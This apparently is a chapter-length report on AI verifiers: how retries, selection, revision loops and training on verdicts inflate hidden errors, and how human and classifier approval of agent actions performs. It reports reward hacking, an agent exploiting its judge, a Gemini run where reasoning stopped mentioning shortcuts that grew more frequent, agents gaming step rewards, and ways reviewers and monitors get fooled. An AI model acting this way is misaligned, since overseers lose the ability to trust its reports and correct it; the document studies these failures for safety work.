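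## Selecting and training on a verifier's verdicts

When a verifier rejects a run, a developer can pass the case to a person, but letting the agent try again is cheaper. Developers can also use the verdicts to choose which of several runs to keep, or which behaviour to reward in training. They usually measure a verifier's accuracy on runs that its verdicts did not select or shape. Once they use the verdicts to select runs, the mistakes that the verifier misses build up in the runs they keep, and its measured accuracy becomes a poor guide to those runs.

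### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On any attempt, the agent solves an easy task 95% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 first attempts, 500 are right and 500 are wrong. The verifier accepts 450 of the right results and 50 of the wrong ones, so 10% of the results it accepts are wrong.

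If the agent instead retries every rejected task until the verifier accepts a result, 34% of accepted results are wrong, although the verifier is exactly as accurate on each attempt as before. To see why, let s be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For tasks with that chance, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9s).

This comes to 0.6% for easy tasks and 68% for hard ones. The verifier accepts only 14% of results on hard tasks, so with one attempt, most hard tasks produce no accepted result. With unlimited retries, every hard task eventually produces one, so hard tasks make up half of the accepted results.

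| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Never accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| 2 | 529 | 91 | 380 | 15% |
| 5 | 582 | 183 | 235 | 24% |
| No limit | 658 | 342 | 0 | 34% |

Retrying is still better than having no verifier. A shop that delivered every first attempt would deliver 500 wrong results, compared with 342 under unlimited retries. The danger is that someone who tested the verifier on first attempts will expect only 10% of accepted results to be wrong.

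In this example, the more attempts a result takes to be accepted, the more likely it is to be wrong. The error rate is 10% for results accepted on the first attempt, 34% on the second, 58% on the third and 68% on the fifth. The shop could therefore send a case to a person after one or two rejections. A better verifier would also help. If it accepted only 1% of wrong results, about 9% of accepted results would be wrong even with unlimited retries.

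The example assumes that the verifier errs independently on each attempt at a task. Consistent errors can be worse. Suppose a judge at the kettle shop wrongly counts the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery. It will reject a legitimate refund every time the agent proposes it, and the retries will end only when the agent refuses the customer.

### Choosing among several runs

A developer can also run the agent several times on the same task and let a verifier choose the best run. More runs make it more likely that one is right, but they also give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. If eight runs are all wrong and the verifier has an independent 10% chance of accepting each, it will accept at least one 57% of the time.

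Fan and colleagues tested this kind of selection with eight runs per task on questions from GAIA. The most common answer was right on 49.1% of tasks. At least one of the eight runs succeeded on 77.4% of tasks, the most any selector could achieve. The table shows four ways of using a judge's verdicts. The combined method first keeps the runs the judge expects to succeed, then chooses among them by their step labels.

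| Judge | Most positive steps | Highest share of positive steps | Outcome verdict alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 45.3% | 49.1% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7% | 45.3% | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 50.9% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 49.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

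Adding step labels to outcome verdicts helped with all five judges, but the gains are imprecise because the test apparently had only 53 tasks (all the percentages are multiples of 1/53). If so, the best result beat outcome verdicts alone by four tasks, and two of the other judges gained only one task each. The best selector missed a successful run on 7 of the 41 tasks that had one. With the weakest judge, the combined method did worse than taking the most common answer, which needs no judge.

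The result also depends on how a developer combines the step labels. For every judge, choosing the run with the most positive steps did worse than choosing the run with the highest share of positive steps, probably because a count favours long runs. The rule for inherited errors had a larger effect. When Fan and colleagues told the judges to label each step without carrying earlier errors forward, the best result fell from 64.2% to 50.9%. Gemini's result also fell, but DeepSeek's result without reasoning rose slightly, so carrying errors forward may help only judges that can trace an error through later steps.

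Much larger pools can work well in mathematics. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem, check each solution repeatedly, and return the one with the highest average score. If the top scores were close, the model compared those solutions in pairs. This method solved 8 of 15 competition problems, while choosing the most common answer solved 4 and a single attempt solved 1. On 140 reasoning questions, the three methods got 97, 75 and 63 right, respectively. Each result comes from one run because the method takes so much computation.

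On one problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The model scored the correct solution at 0.98 and those that answered 1 at no more than 0.36, so it selected the right answer where a majority vote would have failed. But it scored another wrong answer, 6, at 0.76. If none of the 200 solutions had been correct, the method would probably have chosen 6, because it always returns an answer.

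On problems with at least one correct solution in the pool, the model chose better as the pool grew. The researchers think this is because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. They also found that the model was a weak verifier without special instructions, but improved when it compared solutions to see where they disagreed, or rewrote them as formal proofs before checking them.

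### Revising until the judge has no objections

A rejection is more useful to the agent if it comes with reasons. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature Anthropic sells that works this way. The developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader evaluates the agent's finished work without seeing the agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Define outcomes*, the grader explains which criteria the work met and which it failed, and the agent uses this feedback in its next attempt.

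Anthropic reports that the grader raised agents' success rate by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Osmani adds that the figure comes from internal tests on generating structured files. Anthropic's announcement gives gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for presentations, but not the number of tasks or how the company measured success. If Anthropic used the same rubric and grader to measure success, some of the gain could reflect work that suits the grader without being better.

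The retry example would lead us to expect larger gains on harder problems. Unlimited retries raise the success rate from 5% to 32% on hard tasks, but only from 95% to 99% on easy ones. Hard tasks also account for 339 of the 342 wrong results that the verifier accepts. The success rate on hard tasks can therefore improve a lot even when most of the accepted results on them are wrong.

Wrong work is less likely to pass a grader that gathers its own evidence. In Nowicki and Bhat's *Outcomes* (2026), a worked example from Anthropic, an agent writes a research brief with citations. The grader opens every cited web page and checks every quotation, and the agent revises the brief until it passes. These checks should expose an invented quotation, however well it is worded. A brief with only genuine quotations could still mislead by leaving out contrary evidence, unless the rubric also covers omissions.

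Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, studied a similar loop for household tasks. The plans were lists of actions that people had performed in a simulated home, such as picking up a plate or switching on a microwave, and many contained mistakes. The loop works as follows:

1. A judge model reads the goal and the list of actions.
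2. It marks actions to remove, names any that are missing, and gives a reason for each objection.
3. A planner model revises the list accordingly.
4. The judge reads the new list, and the loop continues until it has no objections or five rounds have passed.

After one round, 62% of the plans needed no further changes, rising to 89% after two rounds and 96.5% after three. But the judges caught only 62% to 90% of the errors that human annotators had marked, depending on which models served as judge and planner. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, extra rounds did not improve the catch rate, which was 68% in a single pass and 62% to 68% in the loop.

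Plans can settle quickly while errors remain because the loop removes only errors that the judge can recognise. Suppose a plan starts with E₀ errors, the judge can never recognise a share u of them, and each round removes a share r of the rest. After k rounds, the number of errors left is

Eₖ = E₀ (u + (1 − u)(1 − r)ᵏ).

With 10 errors, u = 20% and r = 75%, the count falls to 4 after one round, 2.5 after two and about 2.1 after three, but never below 2. In their model of the loop, Hariharan and colleagues instead assume that each round removes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of all remaining errors. This cannot hold once the only errors left are ones the judge doesn't recognise.

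Following a judge's objection can also make a plan worse. In one plan for setting a dinner table, the person put a plate on the table, then picked up a second plate and put it there too. The judge could not see the room and marked the second pickup as redundant. A planner that follows this advice leaves the table one plate short, and the judge may then raise no further objections.

The judge's approval at the end of such a loop is therefore not evidence that the plan is correct. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Approval of a first attempt can meet this standard. In the retry example, the verifier is nine times as likely to accept a right result as a wrong one. But when a planner keeps revising until the judge approves, almost every plan ends up approved, whether it is right or wrong. The loop may well have improved the plans, but finding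 the ones that are still faulty requires a check whose verdicts the planner has not used to revise them.

### Training on verdicts

Training changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common method compares each attempt with others at the same task. If attempt j receives a reward rⱼ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the attempt's weight in training is

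Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ) / σ.

Suppose a verifier gives 1 to accepted attempts and 0 to rejected ones. If it accepts seven of eight attempts at an easy task, each accepted attempt has a weight of 0.38. If it accepts only one of eight attempts at a hard task, that attempt has a weight of 2.65, as much as the seven easy ones combined. In the retry example, 68% of accepted results on hard tasks were wrong. Training on those verdicts would therefore put a lot of weight on the results the verifier is most likely to have misjudged.

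Unlike retrying, training also changes how often the agent makes each kind of mistake. Suppose 90% of an agent's wrong results are plain mistakes and 10% are convincing ones. If the verifier catches 98% of the plain mistakes and 18% of the convincing ones, it catches 90% overall. If training then reduces the plain mistakes until half of the remaining wrong results are convincing ones, the catch rate falls to 58%, although the verifier hasn't changed. In a real case, Froger and colleagues' agent learned to exploit a weakness in its judge by writing convoluted code that the judge accepted.

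The risk is smaller when the reward comes from a reliable standard. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with known answers. Some learned only to solve problems. Others learned only to judge whether their own solutions were right, and a program checked each judgement against the known answer. A third group alternated between the two kinds of training.

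| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

The figures are average accuracy at solving problems on six benchmarks. Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text. Training to solve problems did little to improve the smallest model's judging. Its accuracy in judging another model's solutions was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to judge.

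The gains from alternating are only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the study covers just small models and mathematics. Its main lesson for agents is that the reward depended on checking verdicts against known answers, so a model could not increase its reward by writing a persuasive solution or an agreeable verdict. Most agent tasks have no known answer to check against.

Training can also improve a judge where human labels exist. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, rewarding it for matching the human step labels. Its step accuracy on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This shows that a model can learn the labelling standard, but it doesn't show that the model's verdicts would stay accurate if an agent were trained against them.

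Rewards for individual steps need particular care because agents can game them. An agent that earns a point for each approved step can score more by adding harmless steps. If it earns the average instead, it can protect its score by stopping before the difficult part. In Fan and colleagues' data, a weak agent achieved a high share of correct steps this way. Rewards from a rubric can also diverge from independent judgements of quality. In Skalnes and colleagues' test, editing answers to fully satisfy a generated rubric barely improved them by expert criteria.

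### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is valuable evidence for a verifier. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that, during the training of an advanced model, a monitor that read the model's reasoning was much better at detecting reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

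Developers may be tempted to use this evidence in training by penalising a model whenever it writes that it will take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally did this, by applying a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not produce any model that Google released.

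Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

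These figures measure different things. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop would then mostly mean that the model wrote less about each shortcut. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

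Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison is weaker evidence of why shortcuts became more common, since models can learn to take more of them during ordinary training. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

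Even if a penalty applies only to a model's output, it may change the model's reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in simple environments, reports that penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning. The kettle shop could unintentionally cause the same problem by training its agent against a judge that reads only replies. The agent might stop mentioning skipped identity checks in its reasoning as well, and a step judge that reads the reasoning would lose that evidence.

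Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may only push a model towards forms that are harder to detect. This can happen even if a check isn't used directly in training. If developers keep training new models until one passes a final check, they are retrying until the verifier accepts, with whole models instead of single results.

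The same concern applies to reports of progress. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This drop is stronger evidence of better behaviour if the evaluators found the cheating by inspecting the work itself, with checks that weren't used to train or choose the models. If they relied on what the models wrote about their work, Google's run shows how the number of detected cases could fall while the cheating continued.

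## Human judgement as the reference

People supply many of the reference labels that developers use to score verifiers. They also act as verifiers during a run, when an agent stops and asks for permission. A mistaken approval lets one action through, but mistaken labels can make a poor verifier score well, and developers may then rely on it for every later run.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two people label the same way. Suppose two people judge the same 100 steps taken by the kettle shop's agent. Both pass 85 steps, both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 90%.

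Each of them passes 90 steps, so they would often agree by chance. Two people who each passed 90% of steps at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's κ, the measure used earlier to compare verifiers with people, corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The lower figure reflects how little they agree about faults. Of the 15 steps that at least one of them failed, both failed only 5. If they had instead agreed on 45 passes and 45 failures, and still disagreed on 10 steps, raw agreement would still be 90% but κ would be 0.80. Values of κ are therefore hard to compare between tests with different shares of faulty items.

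### Labels made with suggestions from models

Two people labelled each run in AgentProcessBench. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a κ of 0.767, and settled their differences by discussion. In pilot studies, annotators had struggled to label complex tasks consistently. Fan and colleagues therefore gave them the official solutions and labels suggested by three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and told them to check every step themselves.

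Suggestions from models can cause anchoring, in which people stay too close to the answer they saw first. Two annotators may then agree only because they saw the same suggestion. To check for this, a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions, and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without adding much bias.

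The two percentages measure different things, however. The 89.1% is the agreement between two individuals who had the same help, while the 84.06% is the agreement between a new group and labels that the first group had already discussed. The gap could come from anchoring, the harder working conditions or differences between the groups. Fan and colleagues note that the final labels match the three models' suggestions only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which rules out people simply copying the suggestions but not a smaller influence. A more direct test would check whether people who saw the suggestions agreed with them more often than people who didn't.

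The benchmark's results give some evidence against strong anchoring, which should have helped GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 when they were also tested as judges. Without extended reasoning, they matched only 70.1% and 71.4% of the labels, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had supplied no suggestions, matched 78.3%. With reasoning, Gemini matched 81.6%, close to the 84% that the unaided people achieved on their smaller sample.

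### Before and after seeing the verdict

Rosset and colleagues measured more directly how a verifier's verdict influences annotators. At least two outside annotators judged each of 106 runs by a web agent. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and the Universal Verifier's rubric without its scores. In the informed stage, they saw the verdict and the scores, and said whether they agreed. Even the blind labels were not fully independent, because the rubric came from the verifier.

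| Comparison | Outcome, blind | Outcome, informed | Process, blind | Process, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, raw agreement | 79.6% | 82.5% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Two annotators, κ | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Verifier and annotators, raw agreement | 79% | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| Verifier and annotators, κ | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Seeing the verifier's verdict on outcomes brought the annotators much closer to the verifier but hardly closer to each other. Of the 34 outcome labels they changed, 33 were changed to match the verifier and 31 went from success to failure. Raw agreement between annotators rose, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, fell because annotators who label most runs as failures agree more often by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%.

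Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator gave it credit for setting the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same results. Another agent listed parcel-shop services that appeared in none of the screenshots. The annotator had accepted them because they sounded like services the company would offer.

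A persuasive but wrong verdict might have changed labels too. The study cannot show how often, because nobody gave the annotators deliberately wrong verdicts to see whether they would object.

Annotators agreed less about process than about outcomes, and the verdict did not increase their agreement. Judging whether an agent's steps were reasonable leaves more room for interpretation than judging whether it reached the goal. Step checks depend on these process labels. The higher κ in AgentProcessBench suggests that training and detailed labelling rules can improve agreement, although the tasks were different and the annotators had suggestions to work from.

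Experts also disagree about outcomes. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team re-examined 30 web runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them failures under the Universal Verifier's guidelines. In one of those 8, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

### What parity with people shows

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier "agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other". For outcomes, they compare a κ of 0.58 between the verifier and annotators with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. The 0.58 is the average of three verifier runs, scored against the informed labels.

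The verifier's κ with the blind labels is 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators. Raw agreement is about equal, at 79% and 80%, but people counted most of these runs as failures. The published rates imply that a judge that rejected every run would have matched about 72% of the blind labels. The claim is better supported for process, where the verifier's κ with blind labels is 0.43 and the κ between annotators is 0.36 or 0.45, depending on whether they gave scores or yes-or-no answers.

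Where parity holds, a developer could replace one annotator with the verifier and get labels that are about as consistent, though they could still be wrong. Parity is also easier to reach when the question is vague, because people then agree less with each other and the verifier has a lower level of agreement to match.

Equal agreement can also hide different kinds of error. If people make different mistakes, a vote among them removes some, but a verifier may err in the same direction every time. The Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had judged successful in the blind stage, but accepted only 5% of those they had judged failures.

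### How people approve actions

A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most requests are harmless, so approving nearly all of them is not necessarily careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when a proposal gets their attention.

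People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

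*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives a less favourable explanation for repeated approval, which may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Usage figures can't settle the question because they record people's clicks but not whether they checked the request. Refusing a request may also give little assurance. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit.

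An experiment reported by Anthropic measured how accurately people judge permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that approves or blocks actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

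The published counts also show how little the testers would have added to the classifier:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, 110 would still have got through. Users most need a second check on the commands that the classifier allows, but testers caught only 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked.

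The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is large, and the decline during sessions fits what *Let the Agent Do It?* reports about fatigue.

People can also lack the knowledge or information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those 105, users had turned approvals off or allowed everything automatically. In 31, the request contained too little information for users to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. These reports show that people approve actions they cannot assess, but they do not show how often experts would have decided differently.

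Sometimes even an expert cannot judge an action from the request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information may be elsewhere in the run. In Kurady and colleagues' example, the third $90 purchase looks harmless unless the request also shows the day's total.

### When a model gives the approval

Developers have begun to let models decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic made its classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. OpenAI offers a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review*, from OpenAI, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The same actions still need approval, but another agent reviews them instead of the user.

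Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

1. 9,280 actions stay within the agent's sandbox, a restricted area where it may act without asking.
2. The other 720 go to the reviewing agent, which approves 713 and denies 7.
3. After 4 of the denials, the coding agent finds a safer way to continue.
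4. In the other 3 cases, it stops and asks the user.

Without the reviewing agent, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. A low denial rate does not show how many dangerous requests the reviewer approved, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on invented cases in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer denied 90.3% of these. The researchers warn that testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it cannot protect against a model that deliberately disguises its intentions.

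Anthropic tested its classifier on real cases. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check re-examines whatever was flagged.

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
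| 52 real actions that went too far: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

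People still define success in this test. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed could not enter the test set, and the classifier may miss them more often than the 17% measured in the test.

Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The later experiment suggests that few people review so carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

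This is a clear case of trust moving from people to a model, as the relocation claim predicts. But the people being replaced caught few dangerous commands, so the move can still make the agent safer. Users can still change the classifier's rules, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

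Users may have less control when a model reviews an agent's actions than when they review them themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial agents often let users choose only between answering permission requests themselves and relying on a model they can barely adjust. Researchers have proposed stricter systems that need fewer decisions from users, but the commercial agents in the review largely lack them.

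### Human checking as a scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that people's capacity to check work will limit how much value AI can produce. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Companies still have a reason to use unchecked work, since they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk.

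The supply of capable checkers may also shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and agents are taking over those tasks. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, cites related research which found that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%. Meanwhile, experienced workers produce the data that developers use to automate those workers' jobs.

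Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both systems share blind spots. Their argument rests on an economic model, and they did not measure the cost of checking. The approval experiment supports their view that human attention is limited, but it also shows that a model can do some checks far better than distracted people. The shortage of human attention is likely to matter most for work that only an expert can judge, and for the labels used to assess the model's checks.

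Defenders of layered checking reply that people don't have to look at everything. Suppose the kettle shop handles 10,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly, and has a reviewer with time to read 500 runs. A random selection would contain about 5 faulty runs. If a judge flags 80% of faulty runs and 4% of sound ones, it flags 476 runs, 80 of them faulty, and the reviewer can read them all. In this example, escalation (passing only suspicious cases to a person) lets the reviewer see 16 times as many faulty runs in about the same time.

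Escalating more actions to a human reviewer can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the system escalated all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that escalated most routine actions, and never against one that escalated about a quarter of them.

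These results depend on Turan's assumption about how people tire, since no human reviewers took part. Anthropic's testers also got worse over time, but Turan assumes that reviewers start out more accurate than those testers, who missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when fresh. Escalation will help only if people read a short list of suspicious cases more carefully than they read routine requests.

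Escalation also misses any faults that the judge doesn't flag. In the kettle example, 20 faulty runs remain among the 9,524 that the judge passed. The shop can look for them by sampling passed runs at random. If a sample of 300 contained no faults, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed runs are faulty, and the same sample size would be enough even if it handled a million requests. But to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the reviewer would have to read about 1,300 passed runs, and they only have time for 24 after the flagged cases.

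## Does verification only move the problem?

A reviewer who samples the runs that a judge passed is one more fallible check, and critics of layered checking ask what supports that one. Written out in full, the relocation claim is an argument against every verifier:

1. A verifier can be wrong, so its verdict needs support.
2. That support must come from another verifier, from the criteria or from human labels.
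3. Each of these can be wrong too, so it needs support in turn.
4. Therefore, no verdict gives assurance.

The evidence on agents supports the first three statements. Model judges miss faults, generated rubrics leave out criteria, and people disagree about labels. The conclusion follows if assurance means certainty, but by that definition a blood test or a bridge inspection gives no assurance either. It doesn't follow if assurance means justified confidence, as in the engineering standard, because fallible support can still justify some confidence. To reach the conclusion in that sense, critics would need the stronger premise that whatever supports a verdict is at least as doubtful as the work under review.

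*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) defends this premise for some tasks. It argues that the common practice of having one model solve a problem and another verify the solution is "circular design" when checking is almost as hard as solving. It does not apply this objection to tasks such as coding, where a program can test the result.

### An endless chain, a circle or a stopping point

The argument is a version of Agrippa's trilemma, a philosophical problem named after an ancient sceptic. If we ask for a reason for every belief, and then a reason for that reason, the reasons must go on forever, return to something already used, or stop at something that has no further reason behind it.

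All three have counterparts in verification. The kettle shop could use a judge, then a judge of that judge, and so on without end. It could test its judge against labels that the same judge had suggested, which would be circular. Or it could stop at the courier's tracking record and accept the delivery date without further proof.

Philosophers have defended each option, and their defences partly apply here. Someone who stops at the courier's record only has to believe that couriers' records are more reliable than the agent's memory of the conversation, not that couriers never make mistakes. Mutual support can also be evidence. In a crossword, two crossing words support each other because their shared letter might not have matched. A judge and its labels support each other in this way only if they could have disagreed, and they probably couldn't have if the judge suggested the labels. The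 endless chain is less of a problem than it sounds, because the shop only has to extend it until the remaining doubt is too small to affect its decision.

### Where checking is easier than doing

Suppose an agent must pick numbers from a list of 30 that add up to a given total. There are more than a billion possible selections, but anyone who can add can check a proposed selection in a minute. So the checker can be much less capable than the solver and still deserve more trust.

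According to *LLM's Verification Problem*, a person has to translate a paragraph themselves to check its translation properly. The paper also gives the example of an agent that searches a million PDF files for particular tables and reads one number from each. To check a number, a person has to find the same table and read it again.

Developers can sometimes make such work easier to check by requiring the agent to report the page, row and column of each number, so the checker can go straight to it. The checker would then notice a misread number, but not a correction to the table on a later page.

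How much can a verifier help? Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, calculate this for a simple case. A generator produces strings of D symbols, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only acceptable string consists entirely of zeros. With a verifier that checks only finished strings, the generator has to produce an average of

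2ᴰ × D

symbols before one string passes. A perfect step verifier says after each symbol whether the string can still become acceptable, so the generator can replace a wrong symbol at once. It then needs only 2D symbols on average. For strings of 20 symbols, that is 40 instead of about 21 million. For a different task, Botta and colleagues prove that any method without a step verifier needs at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ queries to the generator on average.

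The objection is that a perfect step verifier may be as hard to build as a perfect solver. In the all-zeros task, the verifier only has to look for a 1. In the task with 30 numbers, a finished selection is easy to check, but a step verifier would have to determine whether the numbers chosen so far can still be completed to the right total. Botta and colleagues' own result implies that a fast verifier of this kind could be used to solve the whole problem quickly, and no known method solves it quickly in general when the numbers are large.

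Checking whether an agent's step is permitted can be easy, but a verifier may need to know how to finish a difficult task in order to judge whether the step leaves the agent on course to finish it.

Imperfect step verifiers can still be useful. Botta and colleagues trained one for a model that writes test cases for Python functions. When the model could go back and replace its last few symbols after a rejection, it produced more accurate and more varied tests with less computation. They warn that a verifier's accuracy probably depends on how familiar the text is.

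### Measuring a verifier once

A shop can test a judge on a few hundred labelled runs and then use it on a million. The critics' answer is that the labels may be wrong. But wrong labels only limit what the test establishes. If the judge disagrees with the labels on a share d of runs, and at most a share λ of the labels are wrong, then

judge's true error rate ≤ d + λ.

Whenever the judge is wrong, either its verdict differs from the label or the label is also wrong. If its verdicts differ from 3% of the labels and at most 2% of all the labels are wrong, the judge is wrong on at most 5% of the runs in the test. This holds even if the judge and the labellers make the same mistakes.

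Someone still has to estimate λ, for instance by having experts recheck a sample of labels, and that estimate will have its own error. Each further layer of checking adds to the possible error but doesn't make it unlimited.

Rare faults are a more serious problem. If 1% of runs are faulty, even a judge that passes every run stays within the 5% limit, so the shop also needs enough labelled faults to measure what share of them the judge catches.

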